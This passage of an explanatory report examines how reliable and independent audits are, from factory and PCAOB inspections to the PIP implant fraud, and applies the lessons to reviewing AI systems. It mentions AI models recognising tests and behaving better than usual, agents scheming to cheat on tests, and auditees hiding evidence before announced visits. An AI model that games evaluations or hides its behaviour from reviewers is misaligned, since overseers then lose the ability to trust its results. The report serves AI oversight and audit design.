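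Still, the effect is a reason to be careful with success rates from tests in which faults are common. As a developer repairs its system, the remaining faults become rarer, and a human reviewer may become less likely to find each one.

One remedy is to mix known targets into the work and give feedback on them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced misses, but mostly for the kinds of target they had inserted. Planting faults in a reviewer's everyday work could therefore train the reviewer to look mainly for those kinds of fault. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the low-prevalence effect to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions might help with every kind of fault.

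### When the reviewer knows the client

Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often hire auditors to check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5.

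Factories tend to fix what auditors find, so later audits should report fewer violations anyway. Short and colleagues allowed for this by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for the number of previous audits. The auditing company also said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that returning auditors were simply sent to better factories.

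Nobody checked the factories independently, though, so the study can't show whether returning auditors overlooked violations, forgave them or rightly decided they didn't count. The effect is also small. Auditors reported 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agents paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which is about twice the effect of a returning auditor. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken. On these figures, a new team whose best-trained member had taken two fewer courses would report about as many violations as the returning team it replaced.

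### Whether to rotate reviewers

Financial regulators try to limit auditors' familiarity with the companies they audit by making them rotate. In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit must hand over to another partner at least every five years (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*), but the audit firm can stay indefinitely.

Changing the audit partner has had no clear benefit. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a study of 2,385 compulsory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served, except that companies announced more corrections to their published accounts in the first two years after a change. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes or making their own. A study of 171 changes, reported by CFO Dive, supports the second explanation. It found no material improvement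 after a change, and some evidence that misstatements were more likely in the first year or years.

Changing the whole audit firm might do more than changing the partner. Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang concluded that the US partner rotation rule had not removed the harm that long relationships with an audit firm do to quality, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) reports European evidence that new firms take a fresh look at a client, while new partners within a firm may have limited influence. But a review published by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, found the evidence on quality inconclusive and suggested that compulsory firm rotation may mainly improve the appearance of independence. The question remains unsettled despite much research, including the 128 empirical studies covered in Florio's *A structured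 literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*.

Rotating reviewers may produce mixed results because it ends a relationship that may have made the reviewer lenient, but also loses what the reviewer knew about the system. That loss could be serious in AI, where a new reviewer might take weeks to learn how a system works.

Keeping one experienced person on a new team may not avoid the 4% drop seen in the factory audits, because it appeared when even one member of the team had been to the factory before. Short and colleagues did not test whether the drop was smaller when everyone else was new. It may be better for a new team to form its own view before reading its predecessor's notes, which would keep some of the old team's knowledge without letting that team decide where the new one looks.

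### When seeing cases changes the criteria

A reviewer can also change their standards within a single review. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in a study of nine people who used language models in their jobs, and called it "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. The participants used a tool called EvalGen to write tests for a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. As part of this, they marked a sample of the model's answers as good or bad.

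Five of the nine reviewers wanted to add criteria when they saw mistakes they hadn't anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them started with a rule that every entity the model extracted must be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke the rule, they wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns. One of the two also twice gave an answer a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks.

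Shankar and colleagues argue that people can't fully settle their criteria in advance, because they need to see outputs to work out what they want. They doubt that more time would have solved this, since participants were adapting their criteria to the particular model. But the study was small, used one task chosen by the researchers, and had no independent standard for deciding whether the new criteria were better.

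In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after they had seen outputs. The paper leaves open whether they were learning what mattered or just reacting to the examples. Other researchers have accepted the finding and built on it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that helps users derive their rules from examples instead of requiring the rules at the start.

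For a safety review, relaxing a criterion is more worrying than adding one, because the reviewer may come to accept a fault just by seeing it often. In the invented chatbot review, the 500 replies include five plain leaks and eight pieces of textbook chemistry. If the reviewer counts the first three textbook replies as leaks, then gets used to them and lets the other five pass, the total is eight leaks, or 1.6%, and the safeguard passes under the 2% limit. By the reviewer's original standard, it would have failed with 13 leaks, or 2.6%.

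Pre-registration would forbid this change, but it would also stop a reviewer from responding to an unforeseen fault. A reasonable compromise is to look at a small trial sample before settling the criteria. If the reviewer still has to change a criterion later, they can re-mark all the earlier replies and report the result under both versions.

### When the AI judge or the test changes

An AI judge's standards can change suddenly when its vendor replaces the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark the same 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of a model and its successor. On average, two successors gave higher marks than their predecessors, by 45 and 125 points, and three gave lower marks, by 19, 71 and 133. A school that made the last of these switches would have seen its pupils' average fall by 133 points even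 if they wrote just as well as before. One of the 12 models became unavailable during the study because its provider had classed it as outdated.

Newer versions of a model are not always stricter judges, although people sometimes assume they are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score proposals for machine-learning research. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals but showed no clear change on a broader set. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one.

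If a judge has become uniformly harsher, the user can correct its scores with a simple adjustment. If it now ranks cases in a different order, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the user has to score everything again or keep using the old version of the judge. A judge that gives almost every case in a task the same score is useless for that task.

Only part of the reordering came from the new versions. With Mistral, 59% of the top-ranked proposals changed between versions, just 14 percentage points more than when Zhang and Yang ran the same version twice. With Gemma, 39% changed, which was 35 points more than when they reran the same version.

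A test can also stop working without any change to its questions. If every new model gets 99 or 100 out of 100, the score no longer shows which models are safer. If a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, its score can rise without any benefit to users. Newer models may also have encountered the material before. The new Qwen model correctly identified 29% of the proposals by title, compared with 12% for the old one.

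### Re-scoring a fixed set of known cases

The usual way to detect drift is to keep a set of cases with known answers and give them to the reviewer again from time to time. The cases haven't changed, so if the results change by more than chance would explain, the reviewer must have changed.

How small a change this can detect depends on the number of cases. Suppose a reviewer normally finds 90% of faults and is re-tested on 200 cases that each contain one. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the result, is

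√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

A common rule is to investigate any result more than two standard errors below normal, which here means below about 86%. If the reviewer's true rate has fallen to 80%, the re-test will almost certainly show it. With only 30 cases, the standard error is 5.5 points and the limit is about 79%, so the re-test would miss the same fall about six times in ten.

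Sunkavalli needed far fewer cases, because essay scores contain more information than a hit or miss and each essay was compared with itself across versions. Re-scoring the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100.

Fixed cases can also show whether a falling score is due to the product or to the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a test in which an AI judge regularly re-scored cases that people had already marked, alongside its normal work on a product's outputs. The product can't affect the scores of those cases, so if the scores change, the judge has changed. The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with an unannounced change of judge. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

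Testing too often can cause false alarms. Li found that a common method, which repeats a standard significance test after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Even if each test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of producing at least one. Li's method avoids this problem by using statistics designed for continuous checking.

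Human reviewers are harder to re-test than automated ones because they remember cases. People also miss more faults when faults are rare, and a test full of faults doesn't reproduce that condition. A test with 200 known faults, making up only 1% of what the reviewer sees, needs 20,000 cases. That might be possible for someone who reads chatbot replies all year, but not for a team that audits five companies. Such a team could at least re-mark a few disguised old cases to check whether its criteria have changed.

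Human reviewers don't always drift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* covers professional markers whose work included answers with known scores. Their marks differed from the known scores by 0.16 of a point on average, and this hardly changed over time. Being checked regularly in this way may have helped to keep them steady.

### Why two reviewers who agree may both have drifted

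Organisations often check their reviewers by measuring how well they agree with one another. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but two reviewers who both pass nearly everything will agree on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score, such as Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers mark the same 100 chatbot replies in January and in June, and between those dates both gradually stop counting textbook chemistry as a leak.

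| Number of replies | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both reviewers flag | 18 | 9 |
| Only the first reviewer flags | 2 | 1 |
| Only the second reviewer flags | 2 | 1 |
| Neither flags | 78 | 89 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.89 |

In January each reviewer flags 20% of the replies, so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.96, which gives a kappa of 0.28 / 0.32, or 0.88. By June each reviewer flags half as many replies, but kappa is slightly higher. If the January standard was right, the reviewers now miss about half of the leaks they would have caught in January.

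Reviewers in the same team are likely to drift together, since they see the same cases and discuss them. Two AI judges that run on the same model will change on the same day when that model is updated. Kappa can't reveal this shared drift because it is calculated only from the two reviewers' answers, not from the truth.

Comparing each reviewer with fixed answers works better. Sunkavalli measured agreement between each judge and the original human scores, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. Because the human scores had stayed the same, this kappa clearly shifted in four of the five version changes. But it couldn't show whether a judge had become harsher or more lenient, or by how much, and a user needs to know both to correct the scores.

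## What was found when real audits were checked again

Testing reviewers on cases with known answers shows how they do on those cases. To learn how they do in real audits, someone has to recheck finished ones. The most complete public figures come from audits of company accounts. People have also rechecked reviews of medical devices, hiring software and online platforms, but less completely, and most of the checkers had no list of right answers.

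### How the US regulator inspects audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* describes how inspectors check completed audits. Inspectors choose which audits to look at and which parts of each, and the firm has no say. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm. If they still aren't satisfied, they put the point in writing, and the firm can reply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains that the firm then has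 30 days to challenge the draft report with the board, and can ask the SEC to review the final findings before they are published.

People usually quote the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", which means inspectors judged that the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. The opinion may be about the company's accounts or its internal controls, the procedures that should keep errors out of the accounts.

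In the 2025 inspections, 8% of the audits inspected at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had such a deficiency, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The next two firms had higher rates, which also fell from 2023 to 2025. BDO's went from 86% to 60% to 34%, and Grant Thornton's from 54% to 48% to 33%. Across all firms, inspectors found problems in 39% of the audits they looked at in 2024, according to *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Audits of brokerage firms, which the board reports separately, had faults in 66% of cases in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

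### Why a deficient audit need not mean wrong accounts

The PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026) describes a deficient audit of a client that held assets for its customers and needed passwords stored on mobile devices to access them. KPMG tested this access by examining transactions that the client made after the end of the financial year. It did nothing to establish that the client had the devices and passwords at the year end, which was the date that mattered. The client may well have had them then, but KPMG signed the audit without knowing whether it did.

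Inspectors often can't find out whether the accounts were wrong. They see what the auditor kept and what the company published, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The deficiency rate therefore measures how often an auditor's evidence was insufficient, not how often the auditor's conclusion was false. In the terms used for planted faults, a deficient audit is one that could easily have missed a fault.

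Confirmed errors are much rarer. Inspectors looked at 285 audits at the Big Four and BDO in 2025, and their work led one client to correct its published accounts. The PCAOB's report on BDO (2026) describes the client as a health care company preparing to sell some of its businesses. The company had valued some of those businesses' assets at less than zero, or recorded a loss on a group of assets that was larger than their book value, and BDO hadn't noticed that this broke the accounting rules.

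One in 285 is not a good estimate of how often auditors miss wrong accounts, though, because the inspectors look at only part of each audit and can't see the books. It also leaves out errors found in other ways. In one case in the PCAOB's report on PwC (2026), PwC missed that a client had wrongly classed some convertible debt (debt that the lender can exchange for shares) as a long-term liability. The client later found and corrected the error for reasons unrelated to the inspection, so the PCAOB's category of incorrect opinions excludes the case, although PwC's original opinion was wrong.

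A clean inspection proves little about a firm's audits. The PCAOB cautions that it doesn't try to find every deficiency, and that its reports are no assurance that the rest of the firm's work is free of deficiencies.

Inspectors also look for forbidden ties between auditors and clients. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors identified no breaches of the independence rules at EY. EY reported 105 possible breaches over 12 months, involving 62 clients, or about 4% of the public companies it audits. Thirty-six of these concerned investments in audit clients and involved a member of an audit team. The two counts aren't comparable because EY was checking its whole business and the inspectors only a sample. EY itself judged that none of the breaches had impaired its objectivity in the audits it led.

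The published figures don't show whether audits with such ties also had weaker evidence, because the breaches don't necessarily concern the audits that the inspectors examined.

### How the choice of audits affects the rate

At each of the Big Four in 2025, inspectors picked 48 audits because they looked risky and 12 at random. A team concentrating on particular topics, such as work sent to offshore service centres, picked another four. Most of the deficiencies were in the risky group. At Deloitte, for instance, the PCAOB's report (2026) shows that all three deficient audits were risk picks. Adding up the same counts for all four firms gives:

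| Inspection year | All audits inspected | Picked for risk | Picked at random or by topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 59 of 230 deficient (26%) | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 50 of 255 deficient (20%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 20 of 256 deficient (8%) | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The 8% is therefore not the rate for an average Big Four audit. Three-quarters of the inspected audits were risk picks, which is presumably a much larger share than among audits in general. If only a fifth of all audits were that risky, and the 2025 rates held for the rest, the overall rate would be

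0.2 × 9.9% + 0.8 × 1.6% ≈ 3.3%

This is only a rough guide, because the 1.6% is based on a single deficient audit. At most one of the 48 randomly chosen audits in 2025 had a deficiency, and chance could produce that result even if the true rate were 9%. Even in a randomly chosen audit, inspectors mostly look at the harder parts.

A high deficiency rate isn't always the result of inspectors choosing risky audits. At BDO in 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in 19 of the 22 audits they chose for risk and in six of the seven others, for an overall rate of 86%.

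Picking risky audits makes sense if the aim is to find and correct bad ones. Inspectors also need to pick some at random, both to estimate an average across all audits and to find problems where they didn't expect them, which tests their idea of risk. An AI counterpart to the PCAOB, which some researchers propose, could use both methods, publish the two rates separately, and pick more than 12 audits per firm at random.

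### Better audits or a laxer inspector?

The fall from 20% to 8% is very unlikely to be luck. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, chance alone would produce a fall this large about once in 14,000 times, and a fall as large as EY's, from 28% to 5%, about once in 6,000. The fall could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors picked, since most picks weren't random. But inspectors picked the same number of audits for risk in both years, and the rate fell both among those audits and among the others. The PCAOB warns against comparing years because the mix of audits and topics keeps changing.

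EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the regulator, the PCAOB, may have become more lenient. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, by 9% according to Canadian Accountant. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there (SEC, 2026).

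The blog also notes that all the Big Four reports carried the same date a year earlier, but this time the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Its preferred explanation is that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. It acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. The PCAOB (2026) did update one inspection report after the SEC had reviewed it, though it didn't describe the change in its notice.

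There is also some evidence of real improvement. The rate had already dropped from 26% to 20% in reports that the previous board issued. Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings in 2025, before the new chairman took office in February 2026, had pointed to further progress. Still, by the blog's calculation, the earlier trend would have lowered the rate only to between 14% and 17%. The most likely answer may be a mixture of the two explanations, but nobody outside the process can say how much each contributed to the fall.

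The inspectors could check whether their own standards have drifted by re-marking some disguised files from 2022 or 2023, when 26% of Big Four audits were deficient. If they found the same deficiencies as before, better audits would become the more plausible explanation. A simpler step, suggested in the blog, is for companies' audit committees to ask their auditors which findings were in the draft report but not in the final one.

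The PCAOB is still operating. On 2 November 2026, the SEC approved the PCAOB's amended standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). On 10 November, the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement division (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

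The new board plans to inspect each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Logothetis argues that this will show whether a firm can produce good audits consistently. Inspecting the system could also reveal causes of deficiencies that affect hundreds of audits. But without checking a sample of finished audits, an inspector would have little way to tell whether a system that looks good on paper works.

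### The breast implants that passed

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland relied on checking a manufacturer's quality system and missed a fraud that lasted for years. The manufacturer, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), made silicone breast implants. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system before it could sell them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to do this. PIP had approval for a medical-grade gel but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants.

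TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit, and PIP's staff hid the traces of the industrial gel before the visitors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing.

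A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law then in force did not generally oblige a certifier to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. A certifier had to take the necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

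Whether TÜV Rheinland fully followed the procedure is still disputed. French courts have ruled both ways on its liability, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that it had been negligent. But under the court's reading of the old rules, a certifier could follow them and still miss the fraud. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which created a conflict of interest, but favouritism isn't needed to explain the miss. A certifier with no conflict of interest that announced its visits and read only the documents PIP prepared would probably have missed the industrial gel as well.

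The PIP case shows which kinds of evidence the auditee controlled, but not how often certifiers miss fraud, because it is a single case that became famous for how bad the failure was. PIP could prepare its factory and paperwork for a visit, but would have found it harder to falsify its suppliers' invoices or an implant bought from a hospital. EU rules now require certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to test, without warning, the version that customers are using instead of a copy that the developer supplies for the review.

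PCAOB inspectors have a similar weakness because they see the auditor's file, not the company. If a company deceived its auditor with convincing documents, the file could look complete.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

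The central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a team of 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for published audits, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

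These figures can't show how many of the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace a person's decision or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which of these is true.

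Employers in New York could effectively choose whether to publish their audits, which may also have made the published results look better. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were mostly fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them. PCAOB rates, by contrast, look worse than the average because inspectors seek out risky audits.

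The city's own checks seem to have missed many cases of non-compliance. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one case. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that its auditors had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

If all 17 were real, the department had found at most about 6% of them. But the Comptroller's team called them potential cases, and some may be false alarms. The comparison is still more informative than either count alone, because both teams looked at the same companies. A reader who had seen only the department's figure would have thought compliance was nearly perfect.

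The students and the Comptroller's team looked for missing reports and notices. Neither group repeated an audit or recalculated the impact ratios from the employers' data. So there is evidence that many employers published no audit, but little evidence about how often auditors made mistakes.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor judges whether the service has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks it creates.

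The Act sets out what independence means in some detail:

- The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform or any company connected to it.
- For 12 months before the audit the auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The same auditor may not audit a platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
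- The fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor must also have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. These conditions address most of the threats to independence that accountants identify, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat under the old rules. The conditions also don't require an auditor to show how many faults it typically misses.

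For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty. Ghanem and Al-Bander's lowest-grade rule hides differences in the same way.

Comparing auditors' conclusions on the same duty across different platforms doesn't show how much the auditors disagree. If one auditor passes a video platform's risk assessment and another fails a social network's, they may have applied different standards, or the social network's assessment may have been worse. Standards can differ because the Act requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. Each platform normally has one auditor a year, so the published opinions can't separate the auditor's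 standards from the platform's conduct. Measuring disagreement would require two auditors to judge the same platform over the same period, without seeing each other's work.

The European Commission could provide a partial check, because it investigates platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to data. Comparing such decisions with the auditor's conclusion on the same duty in the same year would show whether the auditor caught the problem. But as with the PCAOB's risk-based picks, the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach, so the comparison would reveal some of the auditors' misses but not how often auditors miss problems on platforms in general.

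### AI audits with no named auditor

There is still little to re-examine for AI systems. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system fits its surroundings. Such an audit might have found the fault in the invented chatbot safeguard. They found 58 relevant documents, about two-thirds of which proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

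Over half of the 58 documents don't specify an auditor role, and only 44.8% use the word "auditor". The word can mean an employee, an outsider or an outsider working closely with the company, and it is often unclear which. Developers take part in 46.6% of the audits, usually because they have access and knowledge that others lack. Nearly three-quarters of the audits are internal. Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification, and the audits are intended to assess 33 different qualities in total.

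The review covers one kind of audit, its searches ended in November 2024, and most of the documents are academic, so it doesn't show that over half of AI audits lack an auditor. Some of these documents may describe a good reviewer under another name, such as a radiologist who goes through every case the AI got wrong. Sharing the work can also bring in people who know different things, which should reduce the errors that everyone misses.

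Sharing an audit among several people makes the result harder to check later. Davis and colleagues point out that it is often unclear who leads such an audit and who answers for the outcome. They also found audits that claimed to cover a whole system but measured only the model inside it. A PCAOB inspector can judge whether an opinion had enough evidence because a named firm signed it, a published standard sets the evidence required, and the firm had to keep its working papers. If an AI audit has no named auditor and no agreed standard, an inspector would not know whose papers to ask for or what to compare them with.

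## What laws, standards and agreements require of an independent AI reviewer

Several laws, standards and agreements now set conditions for independent reviewers of AI. Few have legal force, and they cover conflicts of interest much more thoroughly than reviewers' mistakes.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord describes four layers of checks, according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team should make sure the monitoring works. The company should then bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of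 its board should receive all the reports.

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight. The accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could both keep the promise with reviews of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such reviews and might gain from stricter rules, but the lack of a definition is plain from the accord itself.

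California passed two laws on independent AI review in September 2026. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework, and the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire such an organisation. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

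California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the governor had asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require the most powerful developers to accept embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law, but in early October 2026 its supporters were still asking for a committee vote. New York City's law on audits of hiring software is already in force, and state lawmakers want more protection from the most advanced systems. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lead sponsors of three states' laws, cites AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests. Such cheating is also a problem for any reviewer who relies on tests.

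The European Union's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems and requires an independent body only in some cases. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for firms that certify how companies manage their AI. The certificates these firms issue cover a company's management system, not any particular model. They are useful, but they do not guarantee that a product is safe. PIP, a breast implant maker, had a certified quality system while it filled its implants with industrial silicone.

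Evaluators have written some of the other documents. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter on 18 September 2026 calling for standards. The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These people know the work, but they would also benefit from rules that require more of it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate", alongside risk assessments by the developers' internal teams.

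### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, and ask for more independence as the level rises.

| Level | Length of the review | What it could still miss | Conditions on the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that only skilled testing brings out | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
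| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Problems in parts that nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, disclosed contract terms |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Payment from someone other than the auditee; an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several independently selected teams; probably government involvement |

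They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that a review would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

The White House deadlines leave time for AAL-1 at most. The companies aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). An auditor hired just before the 31 December deadline would have about a month to produce something for that review.

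AAL-3 is out of reach mainly for technical reasons. For example, auditors would need reliable ways to account for a company's computing power, so that it couldn't train a model in secret. But paying the auditor from an independent source needs no new technology, and a company could agree to it for an AAL-1 review. Brundage and colleagues want progress on such payment arrangements by the end of 2026.

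### Nine conditions

The accord contains none of the detailed conditions below. California's two laws and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues cover most of them, though often in different ways.

| Condition | California's 2026 laws | Brundage and colleagues | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | No financial interest likely to impair independence | Lead auditors hold no shares in the auditee directly | Mostly practice in finance |
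| Who appoints | The developer | Independent selection at AAL-4 | Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Who pays | The auditee may, if pay doesn't depend on results | Someone else from AAL-3 | Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Other business | No business relationship likely to impair independence | Strict separation from consulting | Mostly practice in finance |
| Staff moves | No job talks during the audit | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Mostly practice in finance |
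| Access | No right to it in SB 813 | Deeper at each level | Mixed results in AuditBench |
| Control of method | Freedom from the auditee's control over conclusions | Reviewer sets measures and criteria | Theory and engineering experience |
| Right to publish | Yearly report on methods under SB 813 | Summary or redacted report for outsiders | Surveys of pressure on internal auditors |
| Oversight of the reviewer | Removal from the register or loss of designation | A body that inspects audits | Gujarat, and less clearly the PCAOB |

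Practice in finance is weak evidence, because a rule can be standard without anyone having shown that it makes audits more accurate.

### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The best experimental evidence is about who appoints and pays the auditor, but few of these documents take either role away from the auditee. The Gujarat reform took away both, though it also raised fees and added checks.

SB 813 lets a state agency decide who qualifies as a verification organisation, but the developer can still choose among them. Gujarat's auditors were also qualified and certified before the reform, but plants could choose lenient ones. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the risk to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)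 reports that OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of an outside team.

SB 813 lets reviewers charge the auditee market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support the same ban, which they trace to AEF-1. They consider it insufficient because an auditor may still think future work depends on a favourable finding.

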